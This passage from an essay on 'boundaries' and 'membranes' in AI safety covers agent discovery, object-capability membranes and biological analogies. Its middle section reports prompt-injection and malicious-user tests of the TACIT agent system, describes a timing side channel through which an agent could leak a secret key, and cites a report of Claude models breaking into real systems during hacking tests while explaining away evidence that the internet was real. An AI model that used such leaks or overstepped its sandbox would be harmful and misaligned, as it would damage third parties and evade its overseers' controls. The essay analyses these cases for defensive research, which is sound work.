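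Critch accepted Garrabrant's distinction but wanted to keep "boundary" for both cases, so that the word would still cover social boundaries. He suggested "parts" for groups of objects and "factors" for divisions of states. Garrabrant agreed and said he wanted to limit his own terms to that one post.

Allowing factors makes the definition far more flexible, but it also makes the search much harder. For example, five switches have 32 possible states, and about 300 million yes-or-no questions split those states into equal halves. Only five of those questions are about a single switch. Garrabrant observed that anyone who starts from ready-made objects has already done half the work of finding a boundary, though he added that this argument is weaker than it sounds. He once hoped to discover a single true way of factoring the world, but no longer expects things to be that simple. Without a single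 true factoring, a search for agents needs some other way to choose among the divisions.

### Moving the cheese

An older approach is to interfere with a system and see whether it adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right square nine times in ten and otherwise in the left. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way.

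| What the experimenters change | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese is in the left square nine times in ten | 70% | 30% |
| Mouse slides the wrong way three times in four | 70% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 70% |

A mouse counts as an agent if it learns about each change, perhaps over many trials, and then chooses the better direction. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't count, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The method also shows that the mouse's position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese, because it would stop adjusting to the ice if its chance of cheese no longer depended on where it ended up.

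Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram of decisions and goals if, among other assumptions, the agents respond optimally and the experimenters can alter how each variable depends on the others. But the variables in the diagram are the mouse's choice, the mouse's position and whether the mouse gets the cheese. All three are defined in terms of the mouse, whichever square it occupies, so the experimenters never have to identify the mouse from the state of the squares.

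Whether something counts as an agent also depends on how much one includes. An existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room. But the thermostat together with its design process is one, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) compares two versions of essentially the same causal model of the mouse, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that includes variables for how the other variables depend on one another.

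Experiments have an advantage over passive observation. One reader of Critch's essay imagined applying his leak measure to Lenia, a computer world in which stable patterns glide about. The reader suspected that in a world containing only one such pattern, many ways of dividing things up would show little leakage by accident. The pattern seems to have a boundary because it survives being shot at, so the world has to include bullets. The reader concluded that boundaries should be based on interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues.

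Lakin suggested that an AI might use this sort of causal discovery to detect people's blankets. Lakin asked a member of the research group behind the method whether it could find agents in the real world, and the answer was roughly "possibly", though this didn't seem to be the group's goal. One problem with using it on people is that if an AI has to interfere with someone to find their boundary, it may cross the boundary before detecting it.

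### Clusters and solar panels

In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), Gunnar Zarncke tries to find agents by observation alone, using unlabelled recordings of numbers. The program discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest into clusters whose variables share a lot of information with one another. It then tests whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer clusters. Once the test succeeds, the program sorts each cluster's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states. Zarncke tested it on simulated agents that were simple controllers in a shared environment.

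The program sorted the variables usefully for simple agents, but it tended to misclassify variables that seldom changed, so Zarncke first had to redesign the agents to avoid rare changes of state. It also merged agents that shared resources or interacted in other ways. This is a serious problem for a safety proposal, because boundaries are supposed to govern how agents treat one another, and the method stops distinguishing agents once they interact. Zarncke argues that such agents lack the causal independence that a strict blanket requires, and that the useful boundary is where an agent can control its outputs in response to its inputs.

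Agents that behaved identically merged as well. A field of separate solar panels that all respond to the sun in the same way came out as one agent, which Zarncke found counterintuitive at first but sensible on reflection. Merging them makes sense as a summary of the data, but someone who owned one of the panels would still want the other owners not to interfere with it.

The program assigns each variable to a cluster permanently, so it can't follow an agent from cell to cell. Zarncke recognises this and suggests looking for quantities that stay the same as an agent moves, which is close to Wentworth's proposal. The post's definition of a blanket requires the next states of the inside and outside to be independent, given the present states of the inside and boundary. Like Friston's condition, it therefore misses the leak when someone overhears fresh coin tosses through a wall. Zarncke says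 the method can't yet discover agents in real-world data.

### A flame on a fuse

Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead do handle movement. Their algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* gives every observed element a label at every moment: environment, boundary or inside. A ball or a point on a fuse can therefore belong to an object now and to its surroundings later. A few hidden quantities summarise each group, and they can influence one another only along this chain:

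environment ↔ boundary ↔ inside

Many labellings fit this pattern, because every element has a blanket at every moment and combining blankets produces more. Beck and Ramstead therefore prefer the labelling that describes the whole system most simply while still predicting the data. They claim only that the labels are useful, not that the resulting objects have any special metaphysical status.

Their most convincing test is a flame travelling along a fuse. The algorithm received the fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points for each of 200 simulated flames. It usually labelled the burning zone as the object and the front and back of the zone as its boundary. The labels moved with the flame and disappeared when it went out. Nobody had told the algorithm where the flame was, so this is good evidence that one can find a moving partition without knowing the object's path. As with the agent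 on the strip, the hidden quantity that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment.

The algorithm sometimes labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead of the flame. Beck and Ramstead ran each test at least ten times and kept the result that scored best on their measure, which favoured the flame. They also chose to measure temperature and fuel, the quantities that make a flame stand out.

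A Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, gave less clear results. An earlier method with fixed labels always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment. Its next most common labelling had the resting balls as the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. People can see the toy either way, but an AI told to leave the boundary alone would protect the resting balls only under the second labelling.

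The last test used a simulation in which attracting and repelling particles form a nucleus and a surrounding membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, two stages of the membrane and two stages of the nucleus. When the membrane grew moving arms, the algorithm labelled it as a different object. This may summarise the particles' behaviour well, but a safety rule has to treat a person as the same person after they change.

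Beck and Ramstead say the method does away with arbitrary boundaries that users specify. Users no longer have to specify where the edge is, but they still decide what to measure, how many objects to allow and how many hidden quantities each may have. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which adapts the algorithm for product design, notes that the algorithm works "without any guidance about what the discovered blanket should *mean* or *do*".

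### Spots that divide

A good partition may not even indicate that anything is inside it. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, studied a simulated chemical reaction that produces small round spots. They drift, compete for a chemical they consume, split in two and die. To account for their movement, Pearson redrew their outlines in each frame using the concentration of a second chemical, then tested whether the edge screened the inside of a spot from a ring around it. Before accounting for the edge, the inside and the ring shared about 0.11 bits of information.

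| What we know about the spot's edge | Information that inside and ring still share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 bits |
| The flow of both chemicals across it | 0.19 bits |
| The concentrations of both chemicals on it | 0.09 bits |

Knowing the flow increases the statistical dependence between the inside and the outside. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so if we know the flow and one side, we can infer something about the other. Knowing the concentration instead reduces the dependence, but only by about a fifth. The same spots, with the same outlines, therefore look more or less separate depending on which variable the modeller uses for the boundary.

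A thick enough boundary does screen off the inside from the outside. When Pearson included a band of the surroundings about as wide as a spot's radius, the inside shared less than 0.01 bits with what lay beyond. But a band around an empty patch of the same size screened it off too, and that band could be a third thinner. Chemicals spread only locally, so any region is nearly independent of whatever is far enough away. These tests compare inside and outside at a single moment, so they test Friston's condition more directly than Critch's infiltration. Still, they show that an AI searching for well-screened regions could find many that contain no agent.

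Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices, because whether something is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary, which causal variables one uses, and what one counts as a goal and as adapting. They quote Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that discovering an agent is "relative to a frame", meaning a choice of variables. They also borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of how they act and perceive, or just another object.

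Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A preference for simple descriptions rules out nearly all the ways of dividing up a burning fuse. It helps less with a blind person's cane. The simplest description might group the cane with the hand when its owner is walking and with the furniture when it is leaning against a wall, even though the owner would object to someone taking it in either case.

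## Membranes in computer security and other boundaries that are only interfaces

Programmers create the boundaries in their software, so they don't have to search for them. One kind of boundary in computer security is called a membrane, but the name doesn't imply that it encloses anything alive.

### A reference is a permission

On an ordinary computer, a program usually runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. A card game can read that person's tax returns, although it has no need to. Object-capability security prevents this. Mark Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) sets out its rules. A running program consists of objects, each of which combines some data with code for responding to messages. An object can affect the outside world only by sending messages to objects that it holds references to. A reference both identifies an object and gives permission to use it, and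 no object can forge one. The card game can't open the tax returns unless it receives a reference to them, even if its code contains the file's name.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are objects. Bob may have had a reference to Carol since the system started, may have created her, or may have been given a reference to her by the object that created him. Otherwise, he can get one only if an object such as Alice, which already has references to both of them, sends it to him in a message. Two groups of objects with no references between them can therefore never become connected, because no object has references to both groups.

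These rules make it practical to give each object only the access it needs for its job, which security engineers call the principle of least authority. In *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, Allison Duettmann (2023) compares it to sending a parcel. If you hand the courier the parcel instead of the key to your house, the worst the courier can do is lose or damage the parcel.

### Alice lends Bob a filing cabinet

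A plain reference is permanent, so Alice can't take it back once Bob has it. In 1974 David Redell described a remedy called a caretaker. Alice gives Bob a go-between that passes messages on to Carol while a switch is on. But this fails if Carol returns references to other objects. If Carol is a filing cabinet and Bob asks for the tax folder, he gets a reference to the real folder, which he can still use after Alice turns off the switch.

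A membrane solves this problem by wrapping every object that passes through it. In Miller's version, Alice runs a short function on her reference to the cabinet and gets back a wrapped cabinet and a switch. She gives Bob the wrapped cabinet and keeps the switch. Bob then asks the wrapped cabinet to open the folder labelled "tax", and includes a reference to an alarm of his, which the cabinet should ring if anyone changes the folder. The call goes as follows:

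1. The wrapper checks that the switch is on.
2. It passes the text "tax" through unchanged, because text is plain data. The alarm is an object, so it gets a wrapper of its own.
3. The real cabinet receives the request, with the text and the wrapped alarm.
4. The cabinet finds the folder and returns a reference to it.
5. The wrapper around the cabinet puts a new wrapper around the folder and gives the result to Bob.

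Bob now asks the wrapped folder how much tax is due, and gets 4,120. Then Alice turns off the switch. All three wrappers check the same switch, so they all stop working at once. Bob gets an error from both the cabinet and the folder, and the cabinet can no longer ring his alarm. Alice didn't need to know that Bob had a folder. Her own reference to the cabinet still works, and she can turn the switch back on.

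| What crosses the membrane | Who receives it | What arrives | After Alice turns off the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text "tax" | Cabinet | The text itself | The cabinet still has it |
| Bob's alarm | Cabinet | A wrapped alarm | The cabinet can't ring it |
| The tax folder | Bob | A wrapped folder | Bob can't use it |
| The number 4,120 | Bob | The number itself | Bob still knows it |

Miller leaves data unwrapped because nobody can revoke what someone already knows. For example, the membrane can cut off Bob's access to next year's figures, but it can't take back this year's, which he already has.

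*What is a membrane?*, a blog post by the programmer ezyang, emphasises that the wrapper should come off when an object returns to its own side. Miller's few lines of code omit this step. If Bob returns the folder to the cabinet there, the wrapped folder gets a second wrapper, and the cabinet then has a reference to its own folder that fails when Alice turns off the switch. Removing the wrapper skips a security check, but this is safe because only objects on the folder's own side can get at the unwrapped folder.

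In a comment on ezyang's post, Miller wrote that he had coined the term "membrane" in this sense but hadn't invented the concept. He traced the concept to a 1989 report on the security design of the KeyKOS operating system, written years before he gave the mechanism its biological name.

### Ways around the wrapper

The membrane pattern doesn't need self-production. A membrane does grow with use, because every object that crosses gets a wrapper, which can produce more wrappers. But the cabinet and its folders don't make the wrappers, and nothing repairs a faulty one. If Alice had known in advance what would cross, she could have written every wrapper by hand and been just as safe.

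The membrane depends on information flow. Suppose the program has a noticeboard that any object can read or write on. The cabinet pins up a reference to the real folder and Bob takes it. Every wrapper still works as designed, but Alice's switch no longer affects Bob's use of the folder. Objects in ordinary Java and Smalltalk can communicate this way, through shared variables, so Miller excludes both languages from the object-capability model. C++ doesn't qualify either, because a program can forge a reference by turning a number into one.

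Miller compares a confined program to a pocket calculator from the days before wireless. You might not trust the manufacturer to get the sums right, but you could enter your finances without worrying that the manufacturer would receive them, because you could see that no wires came out of the case. A hidden radio would remove that privacy without changing the case or the buttons. The buttons are the calculator's interface, and what you enter through them stays private only if the calculator has no other way to send it out.

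A software interface can also be leaky in itself. Van Cutsem's 2026 lecture slides, *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, describe two untrusted modules that share a message log. One module, Alice, should only be able to write to the log, and the other, Bob, should only be able to read it. In ordinary JavaScript, Bob can load the file system by name and steal passwords from it, although nobody gave him a reference to it. He can also replace the built-in operation for adding an item to a list, so that Alice's messages disappear before they reach the log. Both attacks bypass the log's interface. Bob can also erase the messages through the interface, because the log responds to a read request by returning its actual list of messages, which he can then empty.

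Hardened JavaScript, a restricted version of the language, makes the built-in operations unchangeable and starts each module without access to files. This stops the attacks that go around the log, but the programmer still has to make the log return a copy of its list. Several companies, including Salesforce, use Hardened JavaScript to isolate modules from one another.

The switch also needs a working connection. If the wrapped cabinet is on another computer and the network fails before Alice's "off" message arrives, Bob keeps his access. Miller suggests a dead man's switch, which turns itself off if it loses contact with Alice for too long.

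It is harder to keep permissions separate from data when computers that don't trust one another communicate over the internet. Such a computer can prove its identity only by knowing certain secrets. If it sends another machine all its cryptographic keys, that machine can do everything the first was allowed to do. Miller concludes that any channel between such machines that can carry data can also carry permissions. A wrapper that lets ordinary data through can't stop permissions from passing with it.

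A software membrane is therefore an interface set by convention, enforced by a program and built on a causal partition. The programmer decides which requests to allow, and the partition ensures that requests are the only way in. Critch's infiltration measure could in principle detect the noticeboard, but not whether Alice meant Bob to have the folder.

### Secrets that an AI agent can use but not read

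*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses capabilities to restrict AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. TACIT is partly a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. The agent has to write short programs in Scala instead of operating its tools directly. The compiler checks which capabilities each program uses before it runs, and rejects any program that breaks the rules.

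Secret files reach the agent in sealed containers. The agent can supply a function to work on the contents, but the compiler accepts only a "pure" function, which holds no capabilities and so can't save a file or send a message. The result comes back in another sealed container. If the agent prints it, the agent sees a row of asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel.

Suppose a user wants to know what has changed between two confidential contracts. The agent can fetch them, run a comparison, have a separate trusted model summarise the differences, and save the summary without reading either contract. An instruction hidden in a contract could still make the summary wrong. But the model that reads the contract has no tools, so it can't carry out an instruction to email the contract to someone.

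TACIT also limits how long access lasts. When the agent asks for a directory, it can use that directory only within one block of code, and the compiler rejects any program that would keep the reference for later. TACIT therefore prevents later use before the program starts, unlike Alice's switch, which cuts Bob off while the program is running.

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project with a directory of access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 injected attacks. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to be entitled to them.

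| Model and type of attack | Trials | Leaks with sealed containers | Leaks without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injected instructions | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious user | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5, injected instructions | 120 | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious user | 11 | 0 | 8 |

Without the containers, the two models kept the secrets in 98.5% and 91.6% of trials. The second figure is high only because most of the trials were injections, and MiniMax usually gave the secrets away when a malicious user asked for them.

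The containers didn't stop the agents from working. Claude completed 99.2% of its tasks with them and 83.3% without, and MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. The researchers caution that Claude's lower figure without containers may be an artefact, because Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack. In separate tests of everyday usefulness, writing Scala raised scores on customer-service tasks by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points but lowered MiniMax's score on a coding benchmark from 43.3% to 41.7%.

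The trials found no leaks, as the design would lead us to expect, since a model can't repeat text it never received. This is good evidence that the researchers built the containers properly, but they checked only whether a secret appeared in the agent's output. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could leak information through timing. It could supply a pure function that takes ten seconds if the first bit of a secret key is 1 and finishes at once if it is 0. The result stays sealed, but the agent can see how long the function took. If it could time the answers reliably, it could learn a 128-bit key in only 128 calls.

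Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a similar system, tracks where data came from while the agent's program runs. Odersky and colleagues argue that this tracking fails once the data enters the model's conversation as ordinary text, and that TACIT avoids the problem by keeping secrets out of the conversation. They also tested TACIT in the four settings of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, with the two models that CaMeL's developers had used. TACIT blocked every attack but one, and the agents were about as useful as they were with CaMeL.

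TACIT's guarantee weakens when an agent starts an outside program, because the compiler can't check what that program does. The researchers recommend also using a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, but this helps only if the isolation works. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) assesses four incidents in which Claude models taking hacking tests broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented this, but also faults the models for recklessness and for explaining away evidence that the internet was real.

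### Would an AI ask first?

Duettmann, Miller and Christine Peterson treat AI alignment as a problem of secure cooperation and want to apply the same principles to relations between people and AIs. In an object-capability program, no object can read or alter another's contents, and each responds to requests only as its own code directs. Duettmann writes that, in human terms, "requests are fulfilled by consent". The two sides have to agree only on the form of requests, so each can improve its own methods without consulting the other. Duettmann hopes that people and AIs could likewise start from a good set of boundaries and renegotiate them as they learn more.

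Lakin's impression, given in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), is that Miller thinks AI safety has little to do with artificial intelligence as such and is mainly a problem of gross imbalances of power. On this view, safety comes from good security and doesn't require an absence of threats. This fits the membrane pattern, which protects Alice even if Bob is malicious.

But it protects her only while Bob is weaker than the platform, meaning the language and operating system that enforce the rules. Miller acknowledges that everyone on a machine depends on its platform. An AI that takes control of the platform can read the folder directly and ignore the switch. Capabilities can keep a power imbalance from growing, because an AI that starts with few permissions has fewer ways to get more. But they don't help much against an AI that can already rewrite the rules.

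The comparison with consent also has limits. An object "consents" whenever its code accepts a request, so an attacker who exploits a bug has its consent, just as the parasite that tricked the paramecium had the paramecium's. Much of an AI's effect on people comes through words, and a membrane, like Critch's formulas, doesn't stop lies. It lets data through unwrapped.

Lakin makes a different comparison between boundaries and computer permissions. Only you can experience what you experience, which resembles permission to read a file, and only you can control your actions, which resembles permission to write to one. But an administrator can reassign a file's permissions, whereas nobody gave you the ability to feel your own toothache, and you can't pass it on. Permissions create a file's boundary, while a person's boundary already exists and the law determines only how far to protect it.

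Duettmann leaves open how to extend Critch's definition to what she calls boundary protocols. Her examples are verbal consent, an administrator's login, and an API, which is the set of requests one program accepts from others.

### Same plug, different contents

The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* proposes that research on boundaries start from an existing mathematical way to describe the set of connections that a thing accepts. The proposal came out of the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop in April 2024, where a small group tried to list the main ideas of a talk and found that each of them had been translating the speaker's symbols into a different kind of mathematics. Under the proposal, researchers would first agree on what they mean by "interface" and "system", so that they can spend their time arguing about "boundary" and "boundary violation".

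In this proposal, an interface is a type, which is roughly a description of how something connects to other things. A system is a particular thing of that type. For example, a thermostat might have the type "takes in a temperature, gives out an on/off signal", and a heater the type "takes in an on/off signal, gives out heat". An interaction is a way of connecting interfaces to make a larger one. If we connect the thermostat's signal to the heater, the combination has the type "takes in a temperature, gives out heat".

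In symbols, let s₁ and s₂ be the two small interfaces, t the large one, and φ the way of connecting them. Sys(t) is the collection of all systems that have interface t. If S₁ is a particular thermostat and S₂ a particular heater, then

Sys(φ)(S₁, S₂) is a system in Sys(t).

Under the formula, plugging two actual devices together in the specified way produces an actual device of the larger type. This holds for any thermostat of the right type, such as one with a metal strip that bends as it warms, one with a microchip, or a person who watches a thermometer and flips a switch. The definition does not depend on whether a system is alive or who made it, which helps an engineer who wants to replace one part without redesigning the rest.

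But if somebody puts the heater beside the thermostat, the heater warms the thermostat directly, and the thermostat keeps switching the heater off before the room gets warm. Our diagram has no connection from the heater back to the thermostat, so it gives the wrong prediction. We can add one, but only after somebody notices the problem. As with the calculator, the description of the interface is reliable only if nothing important happens outside the interface.

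The definitions also don't distinguish permitted connections from forbidden ones. For example, a burglar alarm and a device for disabling it can fit together perfectly. The Topos Institute's proposal leaves "boundary violation" to be defined later, along with time, the possible states of a system and the parts of a system. It gives everyday examples of boundaries that let its author relax, such as the walls of a home, a nation's borders and the temperature set on a thermostat. The thermostat setting doesn't enclose anything, but it is useful because the heating maintains that temperature.

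### What the electrician may touch

Critch's electrician, who may repair your thermostat but not use it to send emails from your account, works within a mostly unwritten interface. Critch uses the example to introduce what he calls scoped consequentialism. A consequentialist judges actions by their results. A scoped consequentialist also pursues a goal, but may consider and use only certain features of the world to do so. The idea comes from the "scope of work" in a contract. An electrician's goal might be a working thermostat, with a scope that includes the wiring and excludes your letters, even if one mentions when the wiring was last replaced. Critch says a scope can limit what someone thinks about as well as what they do.

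Critch thinks it would be a mistake to merge the scope into the goal by subtracting points for anything done outside it. An example shows one reason. Suppose the electrician earns 100 points for a good repair and loses 30 for reading your letters. If reading them would allow a repair worth 150 points, the total would be 120, so the electrician reads them. Raising the penalty to 60 would prevent this, but the electrician would still read them for a repair worth 170. An electrician who treats the letters as out of scope doesn't make this calculation.

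In Critch's account, you are by default the boundary between the electrician and your home. Once you let the electrician in, the agreed repairs become the boundary between the electrician and the rest of your life. From then on, what the electrician may do depends on facts that aren't visible at the front door.

| Situation | May the electrician come in and replace the thermostat? |
|---|---|
| You own the home and asked for a new thermostat | Yes |
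| You own the home and cancelled the job this morning | No |
| You rent, and your lease lets the landlord arrange repairs | Yes, if the landlord asked for it |
| You rent, and your lease requires your consent to each visit | Only if you agree |
| You own the home and asked only for a new socket | Not without asking you again |

The walls, the wiring and the electrician's movements can be the same in every row. To tell a legitimate visit from a trespass, an AI would have to read the lease and the job description, and know what you said on the phone. Under the removal test, removing the agreement also removes the electrician's permission, even though nothing physical has changed.

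Critch suggests that a better understanding of natural boundaries could help define an AI's scope, to the extent that scopes are natural boundaries. His own example suggests that many aren't. In it, an electrician uses your thermostat to email your mother and ask her to bring wire cutters. The message concerns electrical work, but Critch still counts it as a violation because thermostats aren't supposed to send emails and electricians aren't supposed to use your account. A boundary around everything electrical in the house wouldn't rule out the email.

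Capabilities can enforce part of the agreement. You could give the electrician a door code that works from nine until noon, much as TACIT gives an agent a directory for one block of code. But a rule strict enough for a compiler would also forbid harmless lapses like the joke about the television series. Critch even thinks it is somewhat comforting to cross a boundary slightly and find that it's all right. If the electrician finds a burnt cable behind the wall at five to twelve, neither the door code nor the job description settles what to do, so the electrician has to ask you.

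## What the biological words add and what they hide

Mark Miller's use of "membrane" for a software wrapper could do little harm, because any programmer could read the code to see what the wrapper did. Proposals for protecting people from AI mostly have no such code yet, so readers fill in the missing details from what they know about cells. Some of these inferences improve the proposals, but others add claims that biology doesn't support.

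### Letting things in and keeping things going

Unlike "wall", which suggests total separation, "membrane" suggests selective passage, and a cell does have to take in food and release waste. The idea is useful because an AI that never affected anyone couldn't help anyone. Yet Critch's short definition from March 2023, which Lakin quotes, mentions only "approximate causal separation", so whatever gets through counts as an imperfection. Critch includes selective passage elsewhere, in the decision rule that lets one paramecium admit another's DNA.

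A cell membrane selects by size, charge and chemical fit, which are only rough guides to what is good for the cell. Many viruses attach to a receptor, and the cell then pulls them inside with the same machinery it uses for nutrients. Lakin once gave viruses as an example of something that gets in whether we like it or not, but in these cases the cell itself takes them in. The word "membrane" is therefore a reminder that some things should pass, but we can't tell from biology which ones.

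The word "membrane" also suggests something that needs upkeep, since a membrane fails soon after its supplies stop, whereas a stone wall can stand for centuries without attention. That is biologically accurate, and it helps explain why a rule against entry wouldn't save the trout if an AI diverted its stream.

Critch applies the idea to mild optimisation, the problem of designing an AI that doesn't do more than a task requires. He suggests that "enough" usually means enough to keep some living or life-supporting system working, and that "too much" often means violating another system's boundaries. An AI that irrigates a farm would then stop when the crops had enough water, and wouldn't drain a neighbour's well to grow more. The biological vocabulary is useful here, but less so for tasks that don't keep anything alive, such as proving a theorem.

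### Signals without a sender

Critch's most ambitious use of biology is his hope that we can get ideas from embryonic cells about when people should let others influence them. He calls the cells "sloshy bags of water and protein gradients", but they cooperate well enough to build a body. He recommends Tufts University biologist Michael Levin's work on the channels between cells.

The channels, called gap junctions, each connect the insides of two neighbouring cells. According to *Biophysical control of plasticity and patterning in regeneration and cancer*, they let through ions and small molecules such as glucose, up to about 80 times the mass of a water molecule. Most proteins are too big to pass through.

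Levin's 2022 paper *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* explains why these channels might matter for cooperation. A hormone arrives from outside a cell and binds to a receptor on its surface, so the cell can respond to it as an outside signal. When an injury causes a burst of calcium inside one cell, the calcium can spread to a neighbour through a gap junction. Nothing about the calcium shows where it came from, so the neighbour reacts as if it had been injured itself. Levin proposes that this loss of "ownership information" helps to bind many cells into a larger self, which can pursue goals that no single cell has, such as regrowing a limb with the right number of fingers.

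Levin adds that cells can't cheat neighbours to which they are physiologically coupled, because any harm they do immediately affects them too. Suppose two cells are in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. If coupling makes them share the total equally, a lone defector gets only 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

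| What the cells do | Payoffs if separate | Payoffs if coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Only the first defects | 5 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

A separate cell does better by defecting, whatever its partner does, but a coupled cell does better by cooperating. It gets 3 instead of 2.5 if its partner cooperates, and 2.5 instead of 1 if its partner defects. With these payoffs, cooperating is still better when the sharing is unequal, as long as each cell passes on more than 40% of what it gets.

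Biology gives good support to the idea that opening a boundary can produce cooperation, but gap junctions are a much less promising guide to when people should open theirs. They work partly by making it hard for a cell to tell its own history from its neighbour's, and Levin notes that a cell with an open junction is subject to whatever comes through. A person who couldn't tell their own opinions from ones somebody else had planted would be a victim of manipulation. Critch's account of corrigibility forbids an AI to manipulate people in this way.

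The cells of a body also have closely aligned interests because they descend from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes. A skin cell that dies for the good of the body therefore loses almost nothing in evolutionary terms. Two people, or a person and a company, have no such guarantee that their interests coincide.

### Do open channels prevent cancer?

Critch says gap junctions play a role in both forming and destroying cancer. In Levin's 2022 account, cancer genes cause a cell's junctions to close. The cell then disconnects from the larger network, treats the rest of the body as its environment, and multiplies. Taken alone, this account would suggest that openness is healthy for people and isolation is dangerous.

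An earlier experiment from Levin's own laboratory suggests the opposite. In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (2015), Chernet, Fields and Levin put a mutated human cancer gene into one cell of each frog embryo at the 16-cell stage. They had already given some embryos a faulty junction protein that blocks the channels, and others a protein that forms channels that stay open. By choosing which early cells to inject, they changed the junctions on the same side as the cancer gene, on the opposite side, or everywhere. They then counted how many embryos developed tumours.

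| Where the researchers changed the junctions | Tumour incidence with junctions blocked | Tumour incidence with extra open junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Same side as the cancer gene | Fell by 6.6% | No significant change |
| Opposite side | Fell by 15.8% | Rose |
| Whole embryo | Fell by 5.8% | Rose |

The increases ranged from 6.4% to 11.4%. The tumours were also still connected to the surrounding tissue. In all five embryos the researchers checked, a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions had spread into that tissue from the tumour cells.

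Other studies fit Levin's later account better. Chernet and colleagues themselves cite a finding that mice lacking one junction protein developed spontaneous liver tumours 25 times as often. *Nanotechnology and Cancer Bioelectricity* calls the findings on gap junctions in cancer "contradictory". Researchers linked a lack of junctions to more spread in one line of breast cancer cells, but junctions between cancer cells and healthy support cells in the brain helped tumours spread there.

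Critch's description is accurate, since he mentions both formation and destruction. But the effect of an open channel evidently depends on which cells it connects and what passes through it. Anyone hoping to derive a norm for human relationships would first have to decide which influences are good for people, and they can't learn that from embryology.

### Systems inside systems

Biology also makes it natural to think of living things as nested. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes cells with their own Markov blankets inside tissues and organs, all within the organism's blanket. This is more accurate than treating the people an AI deals with as separate individuals, because people belong to families, firms and countries, many of which behave somewhat like agents.

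Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, discusses such cases without relying on membranes. He is interested in systems where it helps to treat at least two layers as agents, which he calls a superagent and its subagents. One can often predict what a corporation will do from its goals, strategy and beliefs about the market, but the behaviour of a random crowd is probably better explained by its members' behaviour and the physics of crowding. Kulveit considers the lack of a good mathematical theory of agents made of agents a critical gap in AI safety.

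A larger agent can be weaker than its members. A university's tea society may have goals and make decisions, but its members can ignore it. In the body, however, cells that pursue their own growth can kill the organism, and the immune system destroys many of them first. The biological comparison therefore encourages people to think that the whole ought to control its parts, though few people would accept this for a tea society.

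Nesting also creates a problem for Critch's definition. Suppose a manager secretly reads an employee's diary. If the employee is the system and the diary counts as part of her viscera (Critch's word for the inside), information has leaked out, which Critch would call exfiltration. If the company is the system and both people are inside it, nothing has crossed its boundary. An instruction to respect the boundaries of living systems doesn't specify whether an AI should measure leaks from the employee or from the company.

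A theory like the one Kulveit wants might describe how the company and the employee influence each other, but it would still need a moral premise to settle whose privacy comes first. Biology doesn't supply that premise, so the idea of nesting is useful mostly because it shows where Critch's definition is incomplete.

### Found in nature, chosen by us

Lakin prefers "membrane" partly because it suggests something that exists in the world rather than a line somebody has drawn. The lipid film around a cell does exist however we describe it. But even with cells, finding the film doesn't always settle how many systems there are. Cells joined by gap junctions share a continuous outer membrane, so we could trace it from one cell to the next through an entire tissue. Whether that tissue counts as one system or many depends on what we want to explain.

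A Markov blanket leaves even more undecided, since one system can have many of them. The word "membrane" makes this easy to overlook, because we tend to assume that a membrane surrounds a natural unit.

The word also suggests that whatever has a membrane deserves protection, but we kill bacteria with antibiotics, and nobody thinks an AI surgeon should spare a tumour because its cells have membranes. Bacteria have membranes too, and they produce themselves as well as anything does. Some tumours are even organised at a larger scale than the cell. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* reports that waves of electrical activity travel through groups of breast cancer cells but not through the corresponding healthy ones.

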